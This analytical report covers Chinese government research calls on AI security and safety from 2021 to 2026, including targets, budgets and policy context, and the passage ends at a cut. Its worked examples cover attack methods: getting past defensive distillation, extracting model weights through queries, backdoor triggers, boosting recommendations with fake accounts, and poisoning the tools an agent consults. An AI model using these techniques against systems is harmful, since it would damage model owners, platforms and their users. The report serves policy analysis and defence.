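| 2022, 2.8 | Security assessment and risk monitoring of algorithms | 1 or 2 | Not published |
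| 2022, 2.19 | Security assessment of recommendation algorithms | 1 or 2 | Not published |
| 2023, 2.2 | Fully homomorphic encryption, including for neural networks | 2, for young scientists | 2 million yuan |
| 2023, 4.2 | Safety and security of self-driving systems | 1 | Not published |
| 2024, topic 8 | Secure training data for a large model in the water sector | For young scientists, number not published | Not published |

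### 2021: 21 methods for 3 million yuan

In Task 1.5, MOST (科技部) asked for research on bias and other weaknesses in AI models, and on defences such as adversarial training and distillation. It also asked for ways to stop people from copying, damaging or illegally distributing models, and for tools to assess trustworthiness, fairness, robustness and explainability.

Each team had to deliver at least five ways to detect or resist threats to classifiers, three ways to remove bias, five robust algorithms, three ways to authenticate a model or trace pirated copies, and five ways to assess security. That makes 21 methods, or about 143,000 yuan per method. MOST did not set a success rate for any of them. The work had to support three development frameworks and networks with over 100 million parameters, about the size MOST had set for testing in the much larger 2020 verification task.

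Distillation shows why counting methods is a weak test. Developers first train one network, then train a second to imitate the first one's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how sharply a network turns its scores into probabilities. With two possible answers whose scores differ by *g*, the higher-scoring answer gets the probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

Suppose the second network trains at *T* = 20 and learns to give the right answer a probability of 98.2%, which takes a score gap of 80. The developers set *T* to 1 when they deploy the network, and the same gap then gives the wrong answer a probability of about 2 in 10³⁵. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the right answer's probability to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero and an attacker who follows gradients can't tell which way to change the pixels.

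But an attacker with white-box access can restore the gradient by dividing the scores by 20, so the defence only hid the weakness. A team could still have counted the defence as one of its five robust algorithms.

Tracing pirated copies is more reliable. The owner picks, for example, 20 unusual images, randomly assigns each image one of ten labels, and trains the model to give those labels. An unrelated model would match each label by chance 10% of the time, and would match at least ten of the 20 only about once in 140,000 cases. A suspect model that matches ten is therefore almost certainly a copy, even if the thief retrained it and made it forget the other ten labels.

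Such a mark is technically a harmless backdoor. A tool that finds and removes backdoors may also remove the owner's mark, so two of MOST's aims for this programme can conflict.

### 2022: stolen models and encrypted training

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) budgeted 366 million yuan for 26 tasks in *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南* (the 2022 application guidelines for the “Cyberspace Security Governance” key special project). Excluding the five tasks for young scientists, the average was about 17 million yuan per task. Three tasks concerned AI security, more than in any other year of the programme.

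Task 1.1 covered systems in which several parties train a model together. MOST named three dangers: data leaks, model tampering and model theft. Federated learning, the subject of a 2021 task in the AI major project, raises the first two. Theft is different because the thief may need only the right to use the model.

Take a model that calculates a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The thief asks for the scores of three inputs:

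- (0, 0) gives 2, so *b* is 2;
- (1, 0) gives 5, so *w*₁ is 3;
- (0, 1) gives 1, so *w*₂ is −1.

The attacker now has the whole model. A model with a thousand inputs would take 1,001 queries. An attacker cannot recover a deep network's parameters this easily, but can train a copy on the network's answers.

The targets for Task 1.1 are among the most precise in either funding line:

| Work | Target |
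|---|---|
| Training and prediction on encrypted data | Training in hours and prediction in seconds, with at least a million parameters and at most 3% lost accuracy |
| Training protected by added noise | At most 3% lost accuracy |
| Training that resists tampering and theft | Over 98% of attacks detected, at most 5% lost accuracy |
| Software | At least three development frameworks and five learning algorithms |

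MOST set no limit on false alarms, so a detector could meet the 98% target by flagging every update. Even a much more selective detector could raise mostly false alarms. If a system receives a million updates, 100 of them from attackers, a detector that catches 98 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest updates will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only about one in a hundred is real.

MOST made one valuable change between the draft, *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, and the final call, which required the team to define its security model by the standards of cryptography, state its assumptions and analyse the system's security systematically. Cryptographers distinguish a "semi-honest" opponent, who follows the rules but tries to learn secrets, from a "malicious" one, who may also send false messages. A method that is perfectly secure against a semi-honest opponent can be useless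 against a malicious one, so without a stated model an assessor could not tell which kind of security the team had achieved.

### Testing the country's algorithms

Task 2.8 of 2022 was the broadest of the programme's AI tasks. MOST asked for a theory of weaknesses in AI, tools that detect backdoors and faulty algorithms, a sandbox for watching algorithms as they run, and a working assessment platform. The ministry tied the task to the state's effort to regulate the algorithms behind online services.

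One way to look for a backdoor is to find, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If nine labels need patches of about 300 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, someone has probably trained the model to respond to a small trigger by giving the tenth label. The method depends on the trigger being small, so it could miss one that tints the whole image slightly.

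The team had to map the threats to at least 100 kinds of algorithm and model and detect at least 100 methods of attack with 90% accuracy. If each method has the same number of test cases, a tool can average 90% across 100 methods by always catching 90 of them and never catching the other ten, and attackers would soon learn to use the ten it misses.

The sandbox had to track algorithms from data collection through training to use, and run on a Chinese supercomputer capable of 1,000 petaflops, or a billion billion calculations a second. MOST did not specify the precision of the calculations, although a chip can do many more per second at low precision than at high.

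Finally, the platform had to monitor and assess over 80% of the algorithms in "key fields", with nodes in at least three provinces. MOST did not list the fields or the algorithms in them, so nobody can check that percentage. Companies would also have to give the platform access, which no research team can arrange without a regulator's support.

### Auditing recommendations, and steering them

Part of Task 2.19 fits its title, which describes a security assessment of the algorithms that recommend news and videos. For this part, the team had to draw up safety requirements in at least five dimensions and 40 monitoring indicators, and apply its assessment to at least ten platforms.

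The remaining requirements concern the users. The team had to sort at least 3 million people on two large Chinese platforms into fine-grained groups, including minors and people in special occupations as groups for "special key monitoring". It had to follow in real time what at least ten such groups read, and track how harmful information and "positive energy" content (the official term for uplifting material) spread among them. It also had to show people information they would not normally choose, with an exposure rate of at least 30%, and recognise such induced exposure with 80% accuracy.

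A simple recommender shows how an outsider can do this. Suppose that when someone watches video A, a platform recommends the other video that A's viewers have watched most. Of A's 1,000 viewers, 100 also watched C and five watched B, so the platform recommends C. An outsider then creates 120 fake accounts and uses them to watch both A and B. Now 125 of A's viewers have watched B, so the platform recommends B to everyone who watches A.

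An auditor needs to try this attack to find out whether a platform resists it, but a propaganda office could use the same software to promote its own material. MOST seems to have wanted both uses, since it included both identifying and "using" outside interference with recommenders (识别与利用) in the research content. Task 2.19 is therefore partly about AI security but mostly about content control.

### 2023: a neural network that cannot see its input

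MOST's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南* listed 19 tasks with a total budget of 228 million yuan. None was mainly about attacks on AI models. The closest were Task 2.2, on encrypted computation, and Task 4.2, on self-driving.

In Task 2.2, young scientists at leading cybersecurity schools were to develop fully homomorphic encryption, which can also multiply encrypted numbers. The main obstacle is noise. In a toy version, the secret key is the number 101, and the user encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small even number and a multiple of 101:

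- 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714
- 1 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 510

To decrypt, the user divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Here, 714 and 510 leave remainders of 7 and 5, so both decrypt to 1. If the server multiplies them, the product leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it correctly decrypts to 1. If the server multiplies by 510 again, the noise grows to 175. This is more than 101, so the remainder is 74, which is even, and the user gets 0 instead of 1.

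Real schemes can reduce the noise during a calculation, but this is slow, and a deep network multiplies through many layers. Many schemes also cannot calculate ReLU directly, so developers replace it with a function built from additions and multiplications, such as (*x* + 1)²/4. This matches ReLU at −1 and 1, but gives 0.25 at 0 and 4 at −5, where ReLU gives 0. The errors can spread from layer to layer and change the answer.

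MOST set targets for both problems. The system had to run at least three models, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. Average accuracy had to be at least 90% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Processing could take no more than 400 seconds per image on one processor core, or about 46 days for the 10,000 test images. A delay of nearly seven minutes per image could be acceptable for encrypted hospital scans but is too long for detecting pedestrians from a moving car.

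The user must also be able to check that the server did the calculation, and the check must add less than 20% to the calculation time. Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. For example, if a server claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, the user can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, computing *C* by the standard method takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million. Checks on encrypted data are harder but use the same principle.

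These are demanding targets for 2 million yuan. MOST softened them by letting young scientists cover only part of a task.

### Self-driving and both meanings of *anquan*

Unusually, Task 4.2 of 2023 names both senses of *anquan*, functional safety (功能安全) and network security (网络安全), and asks for them together. The two can conflict. When a car's computer detects an intrusion, the secure response may be to shut down the affected part, but that is dangerous if the part controls the brakes.

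The team had to recognise at least 20 kinds of attack, including some that deceive the car's perception of its surroundings. These presumably include adversarial stickers on road signs. MOST required 98% average accuracy. It also limited false alarms to 5%, whereas Task 1.1 of 2022 had set no limit, but it did not say 5% of what. If a system checked for attacks once a second and 5% of its checks produced false alarms, it would raise 180 an hour, too many for drivers to tolerate.

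### Large models, from 2024

The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, China's internet regulator, ran the 2024 round after the government reorganised research funding. The round had eight topics and a budget of 40 million yuan, less than a fifth of the 2023 budget, according to *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2024年度项目* (2024), a Hong Kong Baptist University notice to staff. Topic 8, for young scientists, was secure training on data for a large model in the water sector. Its title covers the model's training data but not the text it generates. It was the first topic in the programme's calls since 2021 to name large models, and it came almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

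A separate national major project on cyberspace security includes work on protecting large models in two of the ten public tasks in its undated third call, *国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南*.

Task 3.7, on cloud computing, covers encrypted training and prediction against both semi-honest and malicious opponents. Protection against malicious opponents may reduce accuracy by at most 1% and must take less than five times as long as protection against semi-honest ones. The team must also identify and block "abnormal behaviour" of large models (大模型异常行为) with over 90% accuracy. This requirement comes closer than any other in the special programme to controlling what a large model does, but the call does not define abnormal behaviour. It could mean leaking a password, producing banned content or running commands that nobody asked for.

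Task 3.9 uses protected hardware instead of encrypted arithmetic. The chip keeps a program and its data in an area that the cloud company cannot read. Before sending anything, the user asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of the loaded program and compares it with the expected program's fingerprint. The two will not match if someone has changed even one parameter included in the fingerprint.

The team must run a model with at least 7 billion parameters in this way on two kinds of Chinese accelerator chip. That is 7,000 times the minimum for encrypted training in 2022, but a protected chip gives a weaker guarantee than encryption. The user has to trust the manufacturer rather than mathematics, and the chip's power use or timing may still give secrets away. Task 3.7 addresses this leakage by requiring methods to detect attacks that steal a model's parameters through such side channels.

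A matching fingerprint also proves only that the right model is running, so if that model has a backdoor, the chip will protect the backdoor too.

Task 3.10, on networks in deep space, covers attacks that could drain a spacecraft's power by feeding its AI inputs that take unusually long to process. The researchers must show that the AI can cope with such inputs.

### AI for policing, censorship and network defence

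Many other tasks in these calls use AI without making it more secure:

| Task | What the AI is for |
|---|---|
| 2021, 1.4 | Profiling anonymous people behind online harms and predicting their behaviour with 90% accuracy |
| 2022, 1.2 | Recognising people and groups across online platforms |
| 2023, 3.3 | Identifying and blocking malicious traffic, a category in which MOST includes hidden VPN traffic |
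| 2023, 3.4 | Working out social media users' opinions, emotions and intentions |
| 2023, 3.5 | Tracing and predicting public opinion, finding susceptible groups and planning how to spread messages |

MOST toned down Task 1.2 of 2022 before the final call. The task in the draft was to match virtual identities with people's real identities. In the final version it was to match the "features" of the two, which may amount to the same thing in practice.

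Trustworthiness matters as much in these systems as in self-driving cars, because a mistake can harm the person it concerns. Task 3.4 requires a model that judges users' opinions to be just over 80% accurate, so it could be wrong about nearly one person in five. MOST required the young scientists of 2021 to address debiasing and robustness, but set no target for either in the five tasks above.

Task 2.1 of 2022, on network defence, required researchers to hide routers and servers from outsiders who use AI to identify them. The protection had to keep the recognition rate of at least three such AI methods to 30% or less. In effect, researchers had to build adversarial examples, which are normally used to attack AI systems, as a defence. Task 3.8 of the national major project also applies AI, using a large language model to help prove ordinary software correct.

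None of the programme's calls from 2021 to 2023 has a task on detecting forged or AI-generated media. The closest is Task 1.5 of 2022, which was for young scientists to detect false information on social networks, both human-made and machine-made, with at least 80% accuracy.

### A different emphasis from the AI major project

The AI major project's tasks on verification and causal reasoning concern whether a model gives the right answer. In the cyberspace programme, MOST focused more on who can read, copy or alter the model and its data. It asked for cryptographic proofs and security analysis, but never for a proof that a neural network behaves correctly. Explainability appears in the 2021 task, but in 2022 it appears only as a general need behind the testing of algorithms.

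The cyberspace targets more often set performance levels, such as a 3% limit on lost accuracy or 400 seconds per image. Cryptographers have long had standard ways to state what a system protects and how much overhead it adds, which probably made such targets easier to write. When the programme turned to AI models themselves, in Task 1.5 of 2021 and much of Task 2.8, MOST again set targets for the number of methods and platforms.

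The two programmes also had different customers. The AI major project mostly needed companies that would pay for part of the work, and its matching-fund ratio was 2:1. The cyberspace programme asked for less, 1:1 in 2022 and usually 1.5:1 in 2023, and exempted basic research and young scientists. Several of its products were for regulators or the police, who don't need a commercial reason to want them.

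Projects in the cyberspace programme could last no more than three years, so those from the 2021 and 2022 calls should have finished by now unless they were extended. No list linking a team to any of the AI tasks has been found, and neither has a final assessment.

### Robots, software and other special programmes

The special programme on social governance centres on *anquan* in the sense of public order. MOST's *“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑”重点专项2023年度公开项目申报指南* set aside 375 million yuan for 25 tasks in support of "Safe China" (平安中国), the state's policy on public security. A task on trustworthy AI would fit under the directions on technology for courts and inspectors, but the programme's stated aims do not mention the security of AI itself. The draft for the following year, *国家重点研发计划“社会治理与智慧社会科技支撑（平安中国）”重点专项2024年度项目申报指南（征求意见稿）*, has the same aims and 23 tasks.

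Mathematics could contribute more indirectly. *“数学和应用研究”重点专项2025年度项目申报指南（征求意见稿）*, a draft call, lists the mathematical foundation of data science and AI first among its five research directions. A better theory of why networks fail on new data would help anyone trying to guarantee their behaviour, but the programme's overall goal is to solve major mathematical and applied problems and does not mention safety.

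The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is now responsible for the programmes on intelligent robots and on advanced computing and emerging software. In 2024 it issued calls for 16 special programmes, including these two (工业和信息化部, 2024). None of the 16 has AI safety in its name.

In December 2025 the ministry (工业和信息化部) announced calls for seven programmes, again including robots and software. It published the notice openly but put the calls behind a login, so the public record does not show whether they contain tasks on AI safety. The notice itself has one general rule on the subject, which covers researchers' conduct rather than funding for safety work. Researchers whose projects raise questions of ethics or of biological or information security must study and obey the relevant laws and ethical norms.

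The ministry also announced a trial of technology readiness levels, a scale that usually runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in real use). For tasks with clear technical structures and numerical targets, it will use the levels to choose and assess projects. A robot could rate highly for long, successful operation in a factory, but the rating would be weak evidence of how well it withstands attacks unless the ministry includes them in the tests.

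## 2023 to 2025: new policy on AI safety and a reorganised funding system

Between 2023 and 2025, China's leaders changed who runs the country's research programmes and gave AI safety a larger place in central policy. The two changes had separate causes, and no public notice from the national AI programme connects its funding to the new policy. The programme's office opened its first known call in November 2025. The tasks in that call are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned safety.

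### A science commission above the ministries

In March 2023 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a plan to reform Party and state bodies. The plan created the Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会), a Party body that decides on strategic research tasks and major research projects and oversees the planning of the national laboratories. MOST became the commission's working office.

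MOST gained influence over strategy but lost much of its daily work. Under the plan, it no longer reviews or manages individual projects, although it still supervises the professional agencies that do. It handed policy on high-tech industry to the industry ministry and policy on farming research to the agriculture ministry. Some of its agencies moved too, including its biotechnology centre, which went to the National Health Commission.

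The leadership justified the reform by citing international competition in technology and foreign attempts to hold China back. It did not mention AI safety as a reason. The provision most closely related to AI safety made the national committee on the ethics of science and technology an expert body under the new commission.

### Many owners, one rulebook

In 2024, MOST and the finance ministry issued new management rules for the National Key R&D Program. Several ministries now run special programmes under these rules. MOST's international cooperation department (科技部国际合作司, 2024) cited them when it opened calls for joint research with other countries. The industry ministry (工业和信息化部) cited them a year later for its seven programmes on robots, software and other subjects.

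The industry ministry also wrote detailed rules, *工业和信息化部主责国家重点研发计划重点专项管理实施细则*. Under these rules, the ministry takes overall responsibility for the results of its special programmes and delegates project management to professional agencies, which it guides. It wants the programmes to create new industries, strengthen the role of companies in innovation and turn research into products. National security is among the general aims of the National Key R&D Program, so a project on secure robots could qualify. But because the ministry is responsible for industrial results, it has more reason to fund work on making robots faster than work on proving that they will not hurt people.

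The national major projects also have different managers now. The National Natural Science Foundation (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026) issued the brain science call as the project's "responsible unit" (主责单位), following annual requirements from MOST and the finance ministry. Hefei University of Technology's list of funding notices from September 2025 includes a cancer and chronic disease project under the National Health Commission and a quantum project whose call Hefei National Laboratory was drafting.

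| Programme | Who issues or drafts the call |
|---|---|
| Intelligent robots; advanced computing and software | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Cyberspace security governance (2024 round) | Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| International cooperation | MOST |
| Brain science | National Natural Science Foundation |
| Quantum communication and computing | Hefei National Laboratory |
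| Cancer and chronic disease | National Health Commission |
| New-generation AI | The programme's own office |

None of these bodies focuses mainly on AI safety. The cyberspace office comes closest, because it also regulates generative AI and could commission the tests it needs for that work, but its 2024 round had only the one topic on a large model.

### From the AI major project to the national AI programme

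The national AI programme is most likely the AI major project under a new name and new management, though its office has not stated this outright in its public notices. The change of name was not specific to AI, since brain science and quantum research were also Innovation 2030 projects before they were called national major projects. In its June 2026 notice, the office also counts the Innovation 2030 projects as national major projects, alongside continuations of older major projects and new ones aimed at 2035.

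In the 2026 call, the office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) sets goals for the programme that include China leading the world in AI overall, becoming a main centre of AI innovation and having fairly complete AI laws and ethical norms. These goals closely follow the 2017 plan's targets for 2030. In 2022, MOST (科技部) still included an older goal of dealing properly with the new problems and challenges that AI may bring, but the office dropped it.

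The classification affects who can apply. Under the June 2026 notice, anyone leading an unfinished national major project or National Key R&D project cannot lead a new project in the AI programme. The office ignored projects that ended by 31 May 2026, so a researcher whose safety project began in January 2023 could have applied if it ran for three years, but would have had to wait if it ran for five. In a small field, the rule could exclude some of the people best able to continue the earlier work.

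It is less clear which institution hosts the office. Its notices give two Shanghai telephone numbers for questions about the programme but no host institution, and the 2026 call mentions a responsible unit without naming it. A national laboratory drafts the calls for quantum research, so a laboratory could also be in charge of AI. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would be an obvious candidate, but this is a guess based on the location and the quantum precedent.

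It is also uncertain whether there were AI calls in 2023 and 2024. None has come to light, but MOST had already limited the 2022 call to registered users, so a later one could have left little public trace. Funding may therefore have continued during the reorganisation.

### What the leadership asked for

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is a diplomatic text addressed to all countries, but several of its proposals are also research problems. The Chinese government called for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It wanted developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control at all times. It also supported technology for governing AI, including the use of AI to prevent risks from AI.

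Each of these would require research first. To sort models by risk, for example, someone has to choose the tests and decide what scores correspond to each risk level. The initiative doesn't specify either, and it provides no funding.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee decided at its third plenum to establish a system for supervising AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The phrase comes in a passage on public security, right after a phrase on cybersecurity. This commits the state to regulation, but only indirectly to the research regulators would need.

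Xi went further at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, calling for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". *新思想引领新征程* (CCTV News 央视新闻, 2026) also quotes his wish to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". At the same session, Xi said he wanted China to concentrate its efforts on advanced chips and basic software, so a funding body could follow the speech without opening any tasks on safety.

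The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which promote AI across the economy, contain the most practical passage on safety. The State Council asked for better safety in models, data, infrastructure and applications. It named three dangers: opaque models, algorithmic discrimination, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It also repeated Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

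Even for a familiar danger such as hallucination, a team needs a measure before it can work towards a target. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while another answers only 65 and gets 5 wrong. The second model has a lower error rate among the questions it answers, about 8% compared with 20%, but it gives 60 correct answers instead of 80. A hospital might prefer the second model and a search company the first. The State Council did not set a measure, which is normal for a policy document, so whoever drafts a funding call would have to choose one.

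In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its proposals for the next five-year plan. The committee called for better AI laws, policies, rules for use and ethical norms, and listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should build its national security capacity. This capacity could include research, but the proposals do not describe any.

Much of this repeats the 2017 plan:

| Request in 2023 to 2025 | Closest item in the 2017 plan |
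|---|---|
| Tests based on levels of risk | Tests and indicators for risk, without levels |
| Explainable AI | Explainability in both research and evaluation |
| AI under human control | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" development |
| Monitoring and early warning | A system to monitor risks and give early warning |
| Emergency response | Ways to handle emergencies in complex AI settings |
| Action against hallucinations | None |
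| National security capacity in AI | Research on how AI affects national security |

The main change was in who requested safety measures and how often. In 2017 the State Council put most of its safety measures near the end of a long plan. By 2025 the general secretary was raising such measures with the Politburo.

The repetition also suggests that the earlier work was unfinished. The State Council had set a target for China to be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025, but that year the leadership was still asking for the systems to do it. Industry moved faster, and in July 2026 CCTV News put the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan, already above the 2017 plan's target of 1 trillion for 2030. Nobody can say how far China fell short of the safety target, because the State Council never defined what being able to control AI safety would mean.

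Official accounts of the period still put development first. *人工智能发展的中国之道* (Qianlong 千龙网, 2026) lists milestones in central AI policy, including the 2017 plan, the 2021 five-year plan and the AI Plus action in the 2025 proposals. It omits the 2023 initiative and the plenum's decision on safety supervision.

### The first call of 2025

The programme's office released its first batch of 2025 projects that autumn. Shanghai's science commission accepted online applications from 7 to 30 November, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. Foreign scientists employed on the mainland could lead projects, as in 2021.

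The Shanghai notice covers only how to apply and gives no tasks, targets, budget or number of projects. No copy of the guide has been found. A task on testing large models would have fitted the policy of the previous two years well, but so would tasks on chips, software or AI for science.

The window lasted 23 days. In 2021, MOST had given teams at least 50 days for the short pre-proposal alone. If the office published the guide shortly before the window opened, teams that already had partners and a plan had a large advantage. Researchers who wanted to bring together, for example, formal verification specialists and a company with a large model would have had little time to agree on the work and the money.

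### Calls behind a login

In 2020, MOST put the full text of its AI call on a public website, but in 2022 it required a login. The office has kept that restriction. For the 2026 call, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) tells researchers to log in or ask the university's research office for the guide.

The restriction also applies outside AI. 新浪科技's *科技部发布4个重大专项、1个重点专项项目申报指南* (2026) includes the same instruction to log in for calls from the National Health Commission. It is a weak form of secrecy, because thousands of people at universities and companies can presumably read the guides, including foreign scientists at a Chinese-American university. It shuts out ordinary citizens and researchers abroad, who have no account.

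How much they can learn depends on whether a university posts a copy. Peking University's medical school posted one in 2022, and South China Agricultural University posted one in 2026. Each copy has the university's name and what appears to be an account code printed across its pages. If the system adds these marks, officials could trace a copy to whoever downloaded it, which might discourage people from posting others.

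This makes the record patchy in a way that can mislead. Suppose a programme has 20 tasks, four of them on safety, and outsiders see six tasks chosen at random. The chance that none of the six is about safety is

(16/20) × (15/19) × (14/18) × (13/17) × (12/16) × (11/15) ≈ 21%

An observer who sees only some of the programme's tasks could easily conclude that it ignores safety, even when a fifth of its tasks are about safety. The risk of this mistake could be higher than with a random sample, because the visible tasks come from whole calls and each call has its own theme.

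Some projects may never appear in a call. The office's 2026 call covers only "open projects" (公开项目), and other major projects use similar terms. The 2025 notice for the oil and gas major project offers just two open projects, and Hefei National Laboratory's draft was for "openly competed" quantum projects. The wording suggests that managers assign other projects directly. If so, safety work that touches on national security would be a likely candidate, and outsiders would not see it.

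Basic research is easier to track than large-scale engineering. The National Natural Science Foundation published its 2025 guide to projects on AI that is explainable and generalisable (able to cope with new cases), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*. Studies of Chinese safety research based on open documents will therefore tend to overstate the share of state funding that goes to basic science and understate the share that goes to large-scale engineering.

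### Whether the policy reached the funding

Chinese officials readily cite a policy when they fund work to carry it out. For example, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) named the national AI Plus action in the title of a call for local projects and cited the State Council's opinions by document number in the opening paragraph. The industry ministry's general office cited Xi's instructions on AI development in announcing a 2025 competition for AI products and technologies (工信厅科函〔2025〕427号).

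Neither Shanghai nor the ministry made safety a main aim. Shanghai's objectives were better models, training data, computing power and services for industry, with targets of at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 model applications by the end of 2027. The ministry's four main directions were the foundations of the AI industry, AI in manufacturing, smart products and shared technical support, which might include testing tools.

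The national AI programme's office cites even less. In its June 2026 notice, it based the call on the programme's unpublished "phased implementation plan" (阶段性实施计划). It mentioned policies on research integrity and limits on applicants' workloads, but not the 2023 initiative, the plenum, the AI Plus opinions or even the 2017 plan, which MOST had named in its calls up to 2022. The unpublished plan may well refer to some of these. The notice for the 2025 call might too, but it was probably similar to the June notice, which reads like a standard form.

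The remaining evidence is timing, which is weak. The 2025 window opened more than six months after the April Politburo session, about ten weeks after the State Council published the AI Plus opinions and two weeks after the Central Committee adopted its five-year proposals. In 2022 MOST had taken about three months to turn a draft call into the final version. At that pace, experts would already have been drafting the 2025 tasks when the AI Plus opinions came out, and the five-year proposals would have come too late to have much influence. The Politburo session could have influenced the tasks, but through its demands for chips and software just as easily as through its demands for safety.

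The office's notice of 27 November 2026 for the programme's first 2027 call requires projects that raise ethical questions to undergo review under measures that MOST and other departments issued in 2023. The June notice did not include this requirement. Under the 2023 measures, outside experts must re-examine some AI research after the institution's own ethics committee has approved it. This includes work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems in dangerous settings. A team building such a system must now show the office that it has undergone the review, but the rule provides no funding to make the system safer.

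## 2026: checking AI for scientific research

In June 2026 the national AI programme opened its first call with a public task list. All six tasks concern AI for science, and Task 4.1 is to build tools that find and correct false statements in a model's scientific work.

The programme's office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) begins the call with the programme's overall aims. These include world leadership in AI, fairly complete AI laws and ethical norms, much wider and deeper use of AI in the economy, society and national defence (国防建设), and an industry that spans core technology, platforms and applications. None of the six tasks mentions defence or law, so progress on those aims must come from other calls or other bodies.

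The tasks fall into four directions, and every project lasts two years:

| Task | What the teams must build | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | AI agents for nine areas of science, such as drug discovery and high-energy physics | Up to 18 |
| 2.1 | Data tools and datasets for ten disciplines | 10 |
| 2.2 | Automatic data feeds from major research facilities | Up to 10 |
| 3.1 | Storage and memory systems for scientific computing | 1 |
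| 3.2 | Software that runs scientific programs on different Chinese chips | 1 |
| 4.1 | Tools to detect and repair scientific hallucinations | 3 |

Task 4.1 is the only task in the fourth direction, a "safe and trustworthy service platform for scientific discovery" (科学发现安全可信服务中台). The Chinese name describes a layer of shared services that many applications can use. The teams must connect their tools to this platform, but no task in the call covers building it. The office also refers to an operating system for scientific agents and a hub for collecting data, and it tells the Task 2.2 teams what to do if the hub is not ready. Other teams are presumably building these parts, perhaps under the 2025 call or by direct assignment, so the programme may be funding more safety work than appears in this call.

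The targets for the agents in Task 1.1 suggest that there will be a lot to check. Each agent must succeed in at least 95% of its tasks and serve at least 30,000 researchers. If every researcher ran one task a week, an agent that just met both targets would fail 1,500 times a week. Some failures are obvious, such as a program that crashes, but an agent can also return an analysis that looks sound but is wrong.

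The office did not require these agents to pass the checks from Task 4.1. That would have been difficult because all the projects run for two years, so the teams will finish the tools at about the same time as the agents.

### What the tools must catch

Task 4.1 covers six problems: distorted facts, unverifiable citations, reasoning that looks consistent but violates the science, infeasible experiments, poisoned outside tools, and errors that grow as agents work together.

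A false citation may refer to a paper that does not exist, or to a real paper that does not support the claim. To find invented papers, a tool can look up each title in a database. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. However, a real paper may be missing from the database, and to check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, the tool has to compare the sentence with the paper's text.

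The office also wants a tool that can trace a number in a model's answer back to the dataset it came from. If an instrument is found to be faulty, researchers could then find the results that relied on it. The target is 85% accuracy. At that rate, if a conclusion draws on three datasets and errors are independent, the tool would trace all three correctly about 61% of the time.

Checking reasoning against science is harder. Suppose a model writes that methane burns as

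CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

The equation CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O has two oxygen atoms on the left and four on the right. A program can reject it by counting atoms and repair it by changing O₂ to 2O₂. But the reverse reaction, CO₂ + 2H₂O → CH₄ + 2O₂, also balances, although carbon dioxide and water do not turn into methane by themselves. To catch that mistake, the program must also calculate energy.

A model can also wrongly infer a cause from a correlation. Barometer readings fall before storms, so a model trained only on the records might infer that a falling barometer causes the storm. A tool that represents the mechanism, in which low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, can rule out this explanation.

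An experiment can be consistent with the laws of nature but impossible in a given laboratory. For example, water stays liquid at 150 °C in a sealed vessel at nearly five times normal air pressure, but not in an open beaker. The tool therefore needs information about the equipment as well as the physics.

Poisoned tools (外部工具投毒) are a security problem because agents consult databases, calculators and search engines, and an attacker can corrupt one of these instead of the model. For example, if an attacker changes a solvent's highest safe temperature in a database from 60 °C to 160 °C, an agent that looks it up can reason correctly and still write a dangerous plan. Comparing two databases would expose the change, unless both got the number from the same source.

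Agents that work together can also pass on one another's mistakes. Suppose ten agents work on a task in turn, each adds an error 5% of the time, and none corrects an earlier one. The final result would contain an error about 40% of the time. A checker that caught and fixed 90% of the errors after each step would reduce this to about 5%.

An error can also look better supported as it spreads. If one agent invents a fact and two others repeat it, a fourth may count three sources. A record of where each agent got the fact would show that the other two got it from the first.

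The office wants the tools to produce records that auditors can check, which it calls evidence chains. These must cover a model's key claims, citations and steps. The tools must also report where an error is and supply a "repair patch". After a repair, the team must rerun earlier tests to check that the patch did not break something else.

Google's *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) presents an experimental system that builds verifiable chains of evidence as it does research, along with an automated audit for AI-written papers. The office instead asked for separate components that plug into models and agents. These could serve many more systems, but they may have to reconstruct the evidence afterwards. A tool might find a paper that supports a claim the model had only guessed, and the record would then wrongly give that paper as the source of the claim.

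### Alignment with science, not with values

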